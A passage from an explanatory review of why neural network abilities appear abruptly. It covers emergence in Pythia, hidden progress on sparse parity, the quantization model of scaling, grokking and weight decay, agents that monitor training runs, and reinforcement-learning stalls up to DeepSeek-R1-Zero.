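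Encouraging the same patterns throughout training left the BLiMP score at 74% and raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. Suppressing them for the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly better loss of 1.75, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the early suppression gave another useful strategy time to develop. With grammatical attention suppressed, this strategy began to lower the loss at about 6,000 steps. Ending the suppression in the middle of that drop produced the worst models, which suggests that a poorly timed change of settings can do lasting damage.

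Competition between strategies may also prolong a plateau. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers learning to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The transformers began with uniform predictions, then based them on how often each symbol had appeared, and finally switched rapidly to using pairs of symbols. There was evidence that the easier method, which was partly successful, delayed the better one.

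### Finding the step at which an ability appears

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The study covers five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten seeds for each. Each of the 50 runs has 154 saved checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, so the team could compare when the same ability appeared in different runs.

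They tested one prompt at a time. If x is the prompt, y* is the right next token and p_t(y | x) is the probability of token y at step t, the point of emergence is

t* = the smallest t at which y* has the highest p_t(y | x)

This is the first training step at which the model's most likely next token is the right one. If the model gave a wrong answer at the end of training, the team counted the ability as never having emerged. Otherwise, they located the change by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints that could contain it. This method relies on models keeping the right answer once they have it, which the team checked. Because the change could have happened anywhere between two checkpoints, they used the midpoint as their estimate.

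One task was to copy the last token of a repeated string. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it. At smaller sizes, only some seeds produced a model that learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but even at sizes where every model learned it, the ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds. Rosie Zhao and colleagues had already found that the seed affects which abilities a model has at the end of training, and these results show that it also affects when they appear.

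The team found the same general pattern on three other tasks. Even small models learned early in training to complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt. Larger models learned to continue a numbered list sooner than smaller ones did. The hardest task was to work out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them would receive something. At around 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, models trained from most random seeds still could not do this.

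On each task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, within about 1,000 steps. Pythia's training covers roughly 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, so 1,000 steps amount to about 2 billion tokens. That is a small part of the whole run, but it is long enough that the probability could have risen gradually between checkpoints.

Baherwani and colleagues regard these jumps as evidence against the idea that emergence is an effect of harsh scoring, because probability is a continuous measure. That goes a little too far, because probability can also make steady progress look abrupt. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 90%, a graph will look flat before it shoots up, but the loss on that token will fall fairly evenly, from 6.9 to 4.6, 2.3 and 0.1. Other evidence is therefore needed to show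 that a sharp rise in probability reflects an abrupt change in ability.

### Putting later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

The team's main support comes from a patching test, which transfers part of one checkpoint's internal activity to another. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it, then did the following:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern.
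2. They ran it through the earlier checkpoint but replaced one head's pattern with the later version, leaving all the parameters unchanged.
3. They measured how much the probability of the right token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They selected up to 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced their patterns together.

A head normally outputs S × V, where S is its table of attention weights and V is the information it can copy from each token. The test replaces S with S′, the later model's attention weights, and keeps the earlier model's V. The head therefore attends to the same tokens as it would in the later model, but can copy only the information that the earlier model computed for them.

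These replacements recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing more heads generally had a larger effect, so no single head explained the jump. For the copying task, the important heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, the pairing Olsson and colleagues had described. Both had gone from nearly uniform attention to a clear pattern.

The result suggests that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to use the information, and mostly lacked the right attention patterns. This is better evidence than finding that the patterns and the ability appear together, because the team changed the patterns and observed the effect on the ability. But copying is an especially favourable case, since most of the task is finding the right token. A calculation that needs several more steps after finding the relevant words might be limited by something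 else. The team also chose the heads that had the largest effect on the same prompt they used for the final test.

Different prompts for the same task could also have different points of emergence. To see whether models used the same mechanism for these prompts, Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts in seven of the 410-million-parameter models. On average, the heads that two prompts shared made up 23% of all the heads on either list, compared with 5% for random lists. The overlap ranged from 7% in one model to 46% in another, so some of these models seem to handle similar prompts in partly different ways.

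If a model learns to answer each prompt abruptly but at slightly different training steps, its average score on a hundred prompts will rise more gradually than its score on any one of them. The team suggests that a model may learn how to copy at one point in training and learn when to copy particular text at other points.

### Why some attention patterns take longer to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks that have one. In the linear-map task, the model receives a row of 16 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and must produce a second row. Each cell in the second row depends on three particular cells in the first. It is 1 if those three contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The relevant cells stay the same throughout a training run, but the model must learn them from examples.

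A model that has found only some of the relevant cells can do no better than guess. Suppose an answer depends on cells 2, 7 and 11, and the model has found cells 2 and 7. Cell 11 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the answer is too. Once the model also finds cell 11, it can always answer correctly.

A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned this task in stages. Its total loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped, and each drop came from learning the three relevant cells for one position in the second row. In one case, the loss for a single position fell between steps 2,500 and 3,000, while two heads went from nearly uniform attention to focusing on the right cells. The loss itself fell abruptly, so the doubt about using probability as a measure does not apply here. Runs with other random seeds learned the positions in a different order and at different times.

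The team then gave the network a hint by raising the attention scores of the relevant cells. Learning became smooth and almost immediate. In a harder version, where each answer depended on eight of 16 cells, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the hint but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. So the plateau came from the difficulty of finding the cells, since calculating the answer from them was easy.

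This difficulty depended on sparsity, the share of cells that matter, and on context length, the amount of material the model has to search. With eight cells, the model could learn the task however many were relevant. With 16, it struggled most when about half were relevant. With 32, it almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless the answer depended on one cell or on all of them.

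The number of possible combinations explains part of this. There are 560 ways to choose three cells from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. However, there are only 496 ways to choose two cells from 32, so the number of combinations cannot explain everything. The longer row made even simple combinations harder to find.

A second task isolated the effect of length. The model received successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. The relevant window was always three cells, and the team kept the number of tokens per batch constant. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows grew, a plateau appeared and lengthened, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Hints about which cells were relevant cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length.

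One rule can therefore produce smooth learning, abrupt learning or apparent failure, depending on how much irrelevant material surrounds the useful part. A developer who stopped the run at step 10,000 would not know whether the model would have learned the task with more training.

In both artificial tasks, the relevant positions are fixed, while an induction head must find a different position in every text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They found that, in this setting, the time an induction head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length made it take about four times as long.

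The artificial tasks also suggest why larger models usually learn sooner. Adding attention heads consistently improved results, perhaps because each head gives training a separate chance to find a useful pattern. On the linear-map task, even 128 tiny heads worked well. But adding layers made that task harder to learn, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. Extra layers did help with the cellular automata when there were many possible rules.

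A different design, MLP-Mixer, helped even more on one of the tasks. It uses a fixed learned table instead of calculating new attention weights for each text, and it learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on cellular automata. Two teams with the same computing power could therefore see an ability appear at very different times if they chose different network designs, and the better design would depend on the task.

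These findings come from small models and short tasks. The largest Pythia model in the study had 410 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and each prompt required only one correct token. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism explains more complex abilities. Writing a working program or planning a research project may require many patterns and calculations, and nobody has shown that learning a few attention patterns makes such abilities appear.

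### Progress during the plateau

A long plateau followed by sudden success could mean that training searches blindly until it finds the right combination. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* on sparse parity, the type of problem used for each position in the linear map. The network sees n random bits and has to learn whether a hidden set of k of them contains an odd or even number of ones.

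If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets. About 15 examples would contain enough information to narrow these down to one, but finding it by gradient steps would take far more work. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small networks on such problems, and most showed the familiar plateau and sudden drop.

Several results were evidence against a blind search. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the network's starting parameters and much less on the sequence of training examples. Making the network wider also brought diminishing returns, whereas a blind search should speed up in proportion to the number of places it searches at once.

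Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training can make steady progress before accuracy improves. From the beginning, the average gradient can differ slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. A single batch may be too noisy to reveal this difference, but the difference accumulates over many steps and eventually outweighs the noise.

A simplified network from their paper makes this easier to see. It divides the bits into k groups, each containing one relevant bit, calculates a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. On average, training changes only the weights of the relevant bits. The weight w_i of the relevant bit in group i grows at this rate:

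dw_i/dt = the product of the relevant weights in all the other groups

With three groups and equal starting weights of 1, this becomes dw/dt = w², which has the solution w = 1/(1 − t). The weight grows slowly and then shoots up as t approaches 1. Suppose each group has 100 bits, and the weights of the 99 irrelevant ones stay at 1. Treating their combined effect as random noise gives approximately these results:

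| Time (t) | Weight of each relevant bit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 50 | over 99.9% |

By t = 0.5, the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes between t = 0.8 and t = 0.95, when the weights have grown large enough to outweigh the noise in all three groups. The network follows the same equation throughout, so an abrupt rise in accuracy doesn't require an abrupt change in how the network learns.

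Barak and colleagues observed similar progress in ordinary networks by measuring how far the parameters had moved from their starting values. The largest movement grew during the plateau, and this growth distinguished a network that was learning from one trained on random answers. With limited training examples, the same kind of task could also produce grokking.

In two of the network designs, the error on sparse parity fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. How sudden the learning looks therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

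If language models also make hidden progress, the right internal measurement might give a developer advance warning of a new ability, but the developer would have to know what to measure. Barak and colleagues knew which bits mattered and had a theory that suggested a suitable quantity. But in Baherwani and colleagues' linear-map experiment, the attention heads became more focused in the same interval in which the loss fell, so tracking their focus would have given little warning. Progress may have been building elsewhere in the parameters, undetected by that measurement.

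### How many jumps could add up to a smooth curve

If networks learn abruptly, it may seem odd that their average loss follows a smooth scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They call each indivisible fact or skill a quantum. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. A network has either learned a given skill or not, and its loss depends on which skills it has.
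2. Networks learn the most useful skills first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for a skill follows a power law, so a few skills are very common and a great many are rare.

If k is a skill's rank, with 1 the most common, the share of tokens that need it is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

The constant α is positive and controls how quickly the frequencies fall. Suppose that each token needs one skill, and that its loss is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. The average loss of a model that has learned the first n skills is a, plus an extra b − a for every token that needs one of the others:

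L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Adding up the terms of the power law beyond n gives a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). So

L_n − a ∝ n^(−α)

For example, take α = 1, so that frequency falls with the square of the rank. Let the loss be 5 on tokens whose skill the model lacks and 1 on the rest. The formula gives:

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a skill not yet learned | Average loss |
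|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.0024 |

When a network has learned ten times as many skills, the gap between its average loss and the minimum of 1 shrinks to roughly a tenth of its earlier size. Learning the 101st skill cuts the loss on the tokens that require it from 5 to 1, but lowers the average loss across all tokens by only about 0.0002.

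Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. A network with N parameters can then hold a number of skills proportional to N, and its loss above the minimum falls as N^(−α). They also assume that a skill half as common takes twice as many training steps to learn. The loss above the minimum then falls as the number of steps to the power −α/(α+1).

Real language models improve much more slowly than the example. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia. Under their theory, halving the loss above the minimum would take about 4,200 times as many skills, nearly all of them rare. This would explain why a company could keep finding new abilities in larger models even while average loss fell very slowly.

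Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by training small networks on 500 parity tasks at once, with task frequencies that followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for the more common tasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that many sudden drops can produce a scaling law, but it doesn't show that language has this structure, because the researchers built the separate tasks and their frequencies into the data.

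The evidence from language is less clear. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. One suggested explanation is that most tokens depend on many skills, as a person's height depends on many genes.

They also tried to find the skills directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those that would change its parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. If the groups corresponded to skills, a graph of their sizes on logarithmic scales should have had a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The prediction is within that range, but the test is weak because the uncertainty is more than twice as large as α, so very different scaling laws would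 also have fit.

### What would refute the idea

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes recent calls for the field to make claims that experiments can prove wrong. A smooth loss curve cannot settle whether the quantization model is right, because a rival model includes the same exponents, α for model size and α/(α+1) for data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents this rival, in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

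Researchers could test this better by choosing tokens that seem to depend on a single skill and measuring their loss at checkpoints only a few steps apart. If the loss still fell gradually, the claim that a skill is either present or absent would be wrong for those tokens. Michaud and colleagues suggest repeating runs with different seeds to rule out jumps caused by noise, but researchers would have to examine each run separately. Baherwani and colleagues' results show that runs with different seeds can jump at different times, so averaging their loss curves could produce a smooth decline even if every run had a sudden drop.

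It would also count against the model if larger networks replaced the mechanisms of smaller ones instead of adding to them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces, and they concede that a smooth underlying process may be a simpler explanation. The theory could also become impossible to refute, because someone could always attribute a gradual improvement to many skills too small to detect. To avoid that, researchers would need to identify the skills independently and predict the shape of the curve before measuring it.

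The assumption that frequency alone determines the order of learning looks too simple. It implies that two equally common skills would appear at about the same time, but in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, lengthening the context could turn an easy task into one that the model never learned during the run. Skills can also depend on each other, as a copying head depends on a previous-token head. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a network of dependencies might be more realistic than a single ranked list.

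These complications limit the model's use for forecasting. Michaud and colleagues propose that developers could predict a future ability by estimating how often that ability would help predict the training text. Developers would probably also need to know how hard the relevant information is to find, which other skills must come first, and how much the timing varies between random seeds.

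## Why can a run left going after it seems finished suddenly generalise?

A network that does well on its training examples but badly on new ones has overfitted. Developers usually stop a run at that point, because further training tends to worsen results on new examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that some small networks reached near-perfect accuracy on new examples when training continued far beyond this point. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, differs from abrupt learning, in which the late improvement is on the training task itself.

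### The forgotten run

Popular accounts say that the OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident. The story goes back to the team's leader, Alethea Power, who told a San Francisco conference in September 2022 that they "got lucky", adding, "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team member training the network went on vacation without stopping the run, and automatic tests alerted the others to the network's accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives a slightly different version, in which Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days rather than hours.

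Power was well placed to know what happened, but the story is anecdotal and its details vary between tellings. The published evidence doesn't depend on the anecdote, because it comes from runs that the team had set to last up to a million steps.

The experiments used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1. The best-known experiment used division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96. There, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The full division table has 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues trained their network on a random half of them and withheld the rest as a test. The network, a transformer with about 400,000 parameters, received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

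The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the withheld entries, it did little better than chance until step 100,000, and it approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on those entries rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so anyone who relied on that loss would have stopped the run. The improvement was less sudden than it looks in the published graph, because the graph shows steps on a logarithmic scale. It came somewhere between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, so it may have taken up most of the run.

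The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. Another table listed the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of that table, training on one percentage point less lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. With plentiful examples, accuracy on training and withheld entries rose more or less together. On some tasks, the networks did not generalise in the steps allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training entries, even with 95% of the table.

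### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

Their network places the numbers around a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. A number a becomes the angle wa, where w is k × 360°/113 and k is a whole number. With k = 1, each number sits about 3.19° further round than the one before. To add 100 and 20, the network combines angles of 318.6° and 63.7° to get 382.3°. A full turn is 360°, so 382.3° is the same position as 22.3°, the angle for 7, which is the right answer because 120 − 113 = 7.

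The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

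With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If the five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is too high by 8 gets about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the waves for any one of the five values made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except the waves for all five cut the loss by 70%. Other networks may solve the same problem differently. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT found a second circular method, and that about 40% of the algorithms their networks learned were variants of these two. The team could not decipher the rest.

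### What happens during the wait

Once they knew the five values, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the run and measure how much the network depended on them at each stage. They kept only the matching waves in the output, to see how well the circular method did on its own. Then they removed those waves, to see how well the network could answer its training sums from memory. The run fell into three phases:

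| Steps | Change inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular method grows, and the training sums come to depend on it | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

The network had therefore built most of the general method before its accuracy on new sums improved. Its answers to new sums probably stayed wrong for so long because memorisation and the general method both contributed to every answer. On new sums, memorisation would add something close to noise, which would outweigh the general method's contribution until enough of the memorisation had gone.

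Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, removes the memorised solution. Here the shrinkage is 0.1% per step, enough to halve a parameter in about 700 steps if nothing else changed it. While the network still makes mistakes on its training sums, the gradient counteracts the shrinking. Once the training loss is close to zero, the gradient is weak, and weight decay favours whichever method gets the sums right with the smallest parameters. Memorising about 3,800 separate sums takes larger parameters than using one method that works for all of them.

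A team at the University of Maryland saw the same replacement in a network whose training data contained wrong answers. According to Quanta Magazine, the network first memorised the errors. After it grokked, it could correctly answer even the questions that had wrong answers in its training data.

Researchers disagree about whether weight decay is essential. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked on modular addition only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler solutions. But Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without weight decay, though it used small random batches, a kind of noise that they found helps networks to generalise. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives, so it may speed up grokking without being necessary.

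### An explanation from the size of the parameters

The circular method is specific to modular arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) offers a more general explanation, based on the overall size of a network's parameters. Training loss is low once the parameters are large enough, but loss on new examples is low only in a middle range of sizes. A network that starts with large parameters can therefore fit its training data quickly, then take a long time to generalise because its parameters shrink slowly to that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. The delay therefore depends on how training is set up, and a developer may be able to avoid it.

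Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, turned the idea into a formula. For the simplest kind of training,

delay ∝ (1/ηλ) × log(V₁/V₂)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. V₁ is the sum of the squared parameters for the shortcut the network finds first, and V₂ is the same sum for the better solution. Halving the weight decay should double the delay. If weight decay is too weak, the network should keep the shortcut, and if it is too strong, the network should fail to learn.

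Truong and Truong report a close match in modular arithmetic, but their results with images are much less convincing. They trained networks to recognise objects in pictures with a coloured border that usually gave away the answer, then tested them on pictures without borders. The delay did not follow the formula. According to the theory, the networks should have kept relying on the border under weak weight decay and moved on to the objects under intermediate decay. But accuracy was 58% to 69% with weak decay and 55% to 58% with intermediate decay. The argument also contradicts itself, because it defines the shortcut as the solution with larger parameters but claims that networks find the shortcut first partly because its parameters are smaller.

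Evidence from outside neural networks supports the broader idea. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are statistical methods without layers or attention heads. They suggest that it can happen in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' findings, which would then describe the form the simpler solution takes in modular addition.

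### Looking for grokking in language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that training language models for much longer could make up for a shortage of good text. Small networks have made up for missing examples with extra training steps, but under very different conditions. Power and colleagues' million-step run went through its 4,656 training entries about 110,000 times. Language models see most of their text once or a few times, so they don't usually train for long on a fixed set of examples they have already fitted.

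In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that went through its training text roughly once. They had to adapt the definition, so they counted a passage as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value, even if the model had not yet trained on that passage. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

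Across ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the model mastered different groups of text at different times, and it mastered test questions similar to each group later. The lag was longer for text that had taken longer to master. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because there was no single moment when the model as a whole began to generalise.

Li and colleagues also found changes inside the model during the lag. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many blocks of parameters in a layer. As training continued, different passages took increasingly similar routes through these blocks, even after the loss on those passages had levelled off. The similarity of the routes closely tracked the model's test scores, and they propose measuring it as a way to monitor a run that takes little computation. But many quantities change steadily during training,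 so a close match in one run doesn't show that the routes caused the improvement.

The evidence that this is grokking is also weaker than it looks in the graphs. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so accuracy in each group had to rise at that checkpoint. With only ten checkpoints, a gradual rise could look like a leap. A more serious problem is that the model kept training on new text during the lag. In the arithmetic experiments, the examples stayed the same, so any late gain had to come from making better use of them. OLMoE may have learned something useful from the later text. A fairer test would train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one on the old text alone and one on new text, and compare the results.

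Between these extremes, Li and colleagues cite work in which small transformers learned to reason about artificial problems only after long overfitting. So grokking isn't confined to arithmetic, but this is far from showing that it produced a notable gain in a leading language model. It may be more likely during fine-tuning on a small data set, because a team can repeat the same examples many times.

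### When patience pays

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy nonetheless advises developers to leave networks training, because they keep improving for longer than people expect. He once accidentally left a model running over the winter break and found in January that it was state of the art. He doesn't mention a sudden jump, so this may have been ordinary slow improvement. He also recommends stopping early when a model is about to overfit.

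Such stories are a biased sample. People probably talk about a forgotten run more often if it produced a record result than if it cost money and left the model unchanged.

Hattie Zhou, a researcher who was not involved in the OpenAI work, asked MIT Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?" A flat accuracy curve does not show that a model has stopped. Nanda and colleagues' internal measures began to improve thousands of steps before accuracy did. But they could define those measures only after reverse-engineering a trained network, and even then they could not predict when accuracy would rise.

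Small networks can be left running cheaply, and Power and colleagues point out that anyone with a single GPU can repeat such experiments quickly. Continuing to train a large model can be extremely expensive. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took 47 days and cost about $2.3 million. In the division experiment, the network needed about a thousand times as many steps to generalise as to fit its training entries. Extending the Olmo run in that proportion would cost about $2.3 billion and take nearly 130 years on the same machines.

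A large pretraining run is also unlikely to benefit from being left running. Its learning rate usually falls on a schedule, as Olmo's did, and once the rate is close to zero, extra steps change the network very little. Power and colleagues did not lower their learning rate in this way, so their late steps could still change the network.

Longer runs also use compute that could go to other experiments. Suppose that one in twenty stalled runs would succeed if it went on for ten times as long. Extending all twenty would take as much extra compute as 180 new runs and produce one success. A team with spare computing power can extend more runs, but it may still do better to spend the money on something else, such as extra data. In the experiment with rearrangements, training on 30% of the table instead of 25% would have shortened the wait by a factor of roughly five to eight.

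Continuing to train is therefore a reasonable bet when each step takes little compute, more data is hard to get, and there is reason to think a simple rule underlies the examples. More training cannot make up for information that the data lacks. When the coloured border matched the object in every one of Truong and Truong's training pictures, accuracy on pictures without borders was 10%, the same as guessing among ten kinds of object.

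A team could still get ahead by continuing a run that its rivals would have stopped, but rivals who learned of this could do the same if they could afford the extra training.

### Agents that watch training runs

AI agents can now do some of the work of monitoring training runs. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved this monitoring. The figure was 35% for launching runs and 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users.

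These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they depend on which tasks its researchers choose to give the agents. The company warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the agents' improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Some of the researchers also said that the agents lacked "research taste", meaning good judgement about what is worth trying.

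That judgement matters for grokking. An agent that notices a crashed run overnight saves computing time, but deciding whether to continue a flat run for another week is much harder, and a success rate for monitoring in general is little evidence of how well an agent can do it. An agent told to end any run that had stopped improving on new examples would have ended Power and colleagues' division run long before step 100,000.

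## Why does reinforcement learning stall and then improve fast?

In the grokking experiments, every training example came with the right answer, so the network got a correction whenever it made a mistake. Reinforcement learning gives a language model much less to learn from. For mathematics and programming, developers now commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks only whether the final answer is right or the code works, even if the solution is thousands of tokens long. A run can stall because the model never succeeds, which leaves nothing to reward.

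### Why a model that never succeeds learns nothing

A widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write a group of answers to each problem. Each answer i gets a reward r_i, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The gradient step makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The problem then adds nothing to the gradient step, apart from any penalty the team uses to keep the model close to its starting point.

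If p is the pass rate, meaning the chance that a single attempt is right, then

chance of at least one success in 16 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^16

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Problems with a success, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 26 |

With 32 problems per step, a model with a pass rate of 0.0001 would succeed about once every 20 steps. A model with a pass rate of 0.01 would also score near zero on an ordinary test, but it would have more than 90 times as many problems to learn from. A small improvement in the starting model can therefore be enough for learning to begin.

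Once learning starts, it speeds itself up, because a higher pass rate produces more successes to learn from. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number θ sets the pass rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training moves θ in the direction that raises the average reward. The pass rate then grows at this rate:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this equation is almost the same as the one for Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network, so the pass rate also stalls and then rises quickly. A model that starts at 10% takes 13 units of time to reach 50%, one that starts at 1% takes 108, and one that starts at 0.1% takes 1,013. The last model stays below 10% for the first 1,000 of those units. The calculation leaves out sampling noise and anything the model learns from other problems.

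The starting pass rate can depend on the wording around the question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have only been pretrained. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the questions, but 0.0% when the questions came inside a set of instructions that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used. The tests used only the model's most probable answers, so random sampling might still have produced some correct ones. Even so, a few lines of text could put two teams training the same model at opposite ends of the table above. Some of the later improvement might also be the model recovering an ability that unsuitable instructions had suppressed.

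The difficulty of the problems matters for the same reason. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from a base model fails when the problems are poorly matched to what the model can already find by trial and error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to test a sample of problems before training and count how many produce groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect. It also describes a run that a developer might have stopped too soon. Accuracy started at about 1.2%, rose to roughly 5% by step 10 and reached 29.7% by step 20. That is about fourfold growth in the first ten steps and sixfold in the next ten, so proportional growth was fairly steady even though the graph appears to show a sudden jump.

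Other stalls last for the rest of the run. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), average accuracy over three seeds rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in 150 steps, then gained only 0.4 points in the next 150. In more than half of the groups, the eight answers were practically all right or all wrong. But around 40% of groups had a useful mix of right and wrong answers, so a shortage of successes probably doesn't fully explain the stall.

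### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its "aha moment"

The best-known experiment of this kind is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual training on worked examples. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before its answer. The run took 10,400 steps and about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

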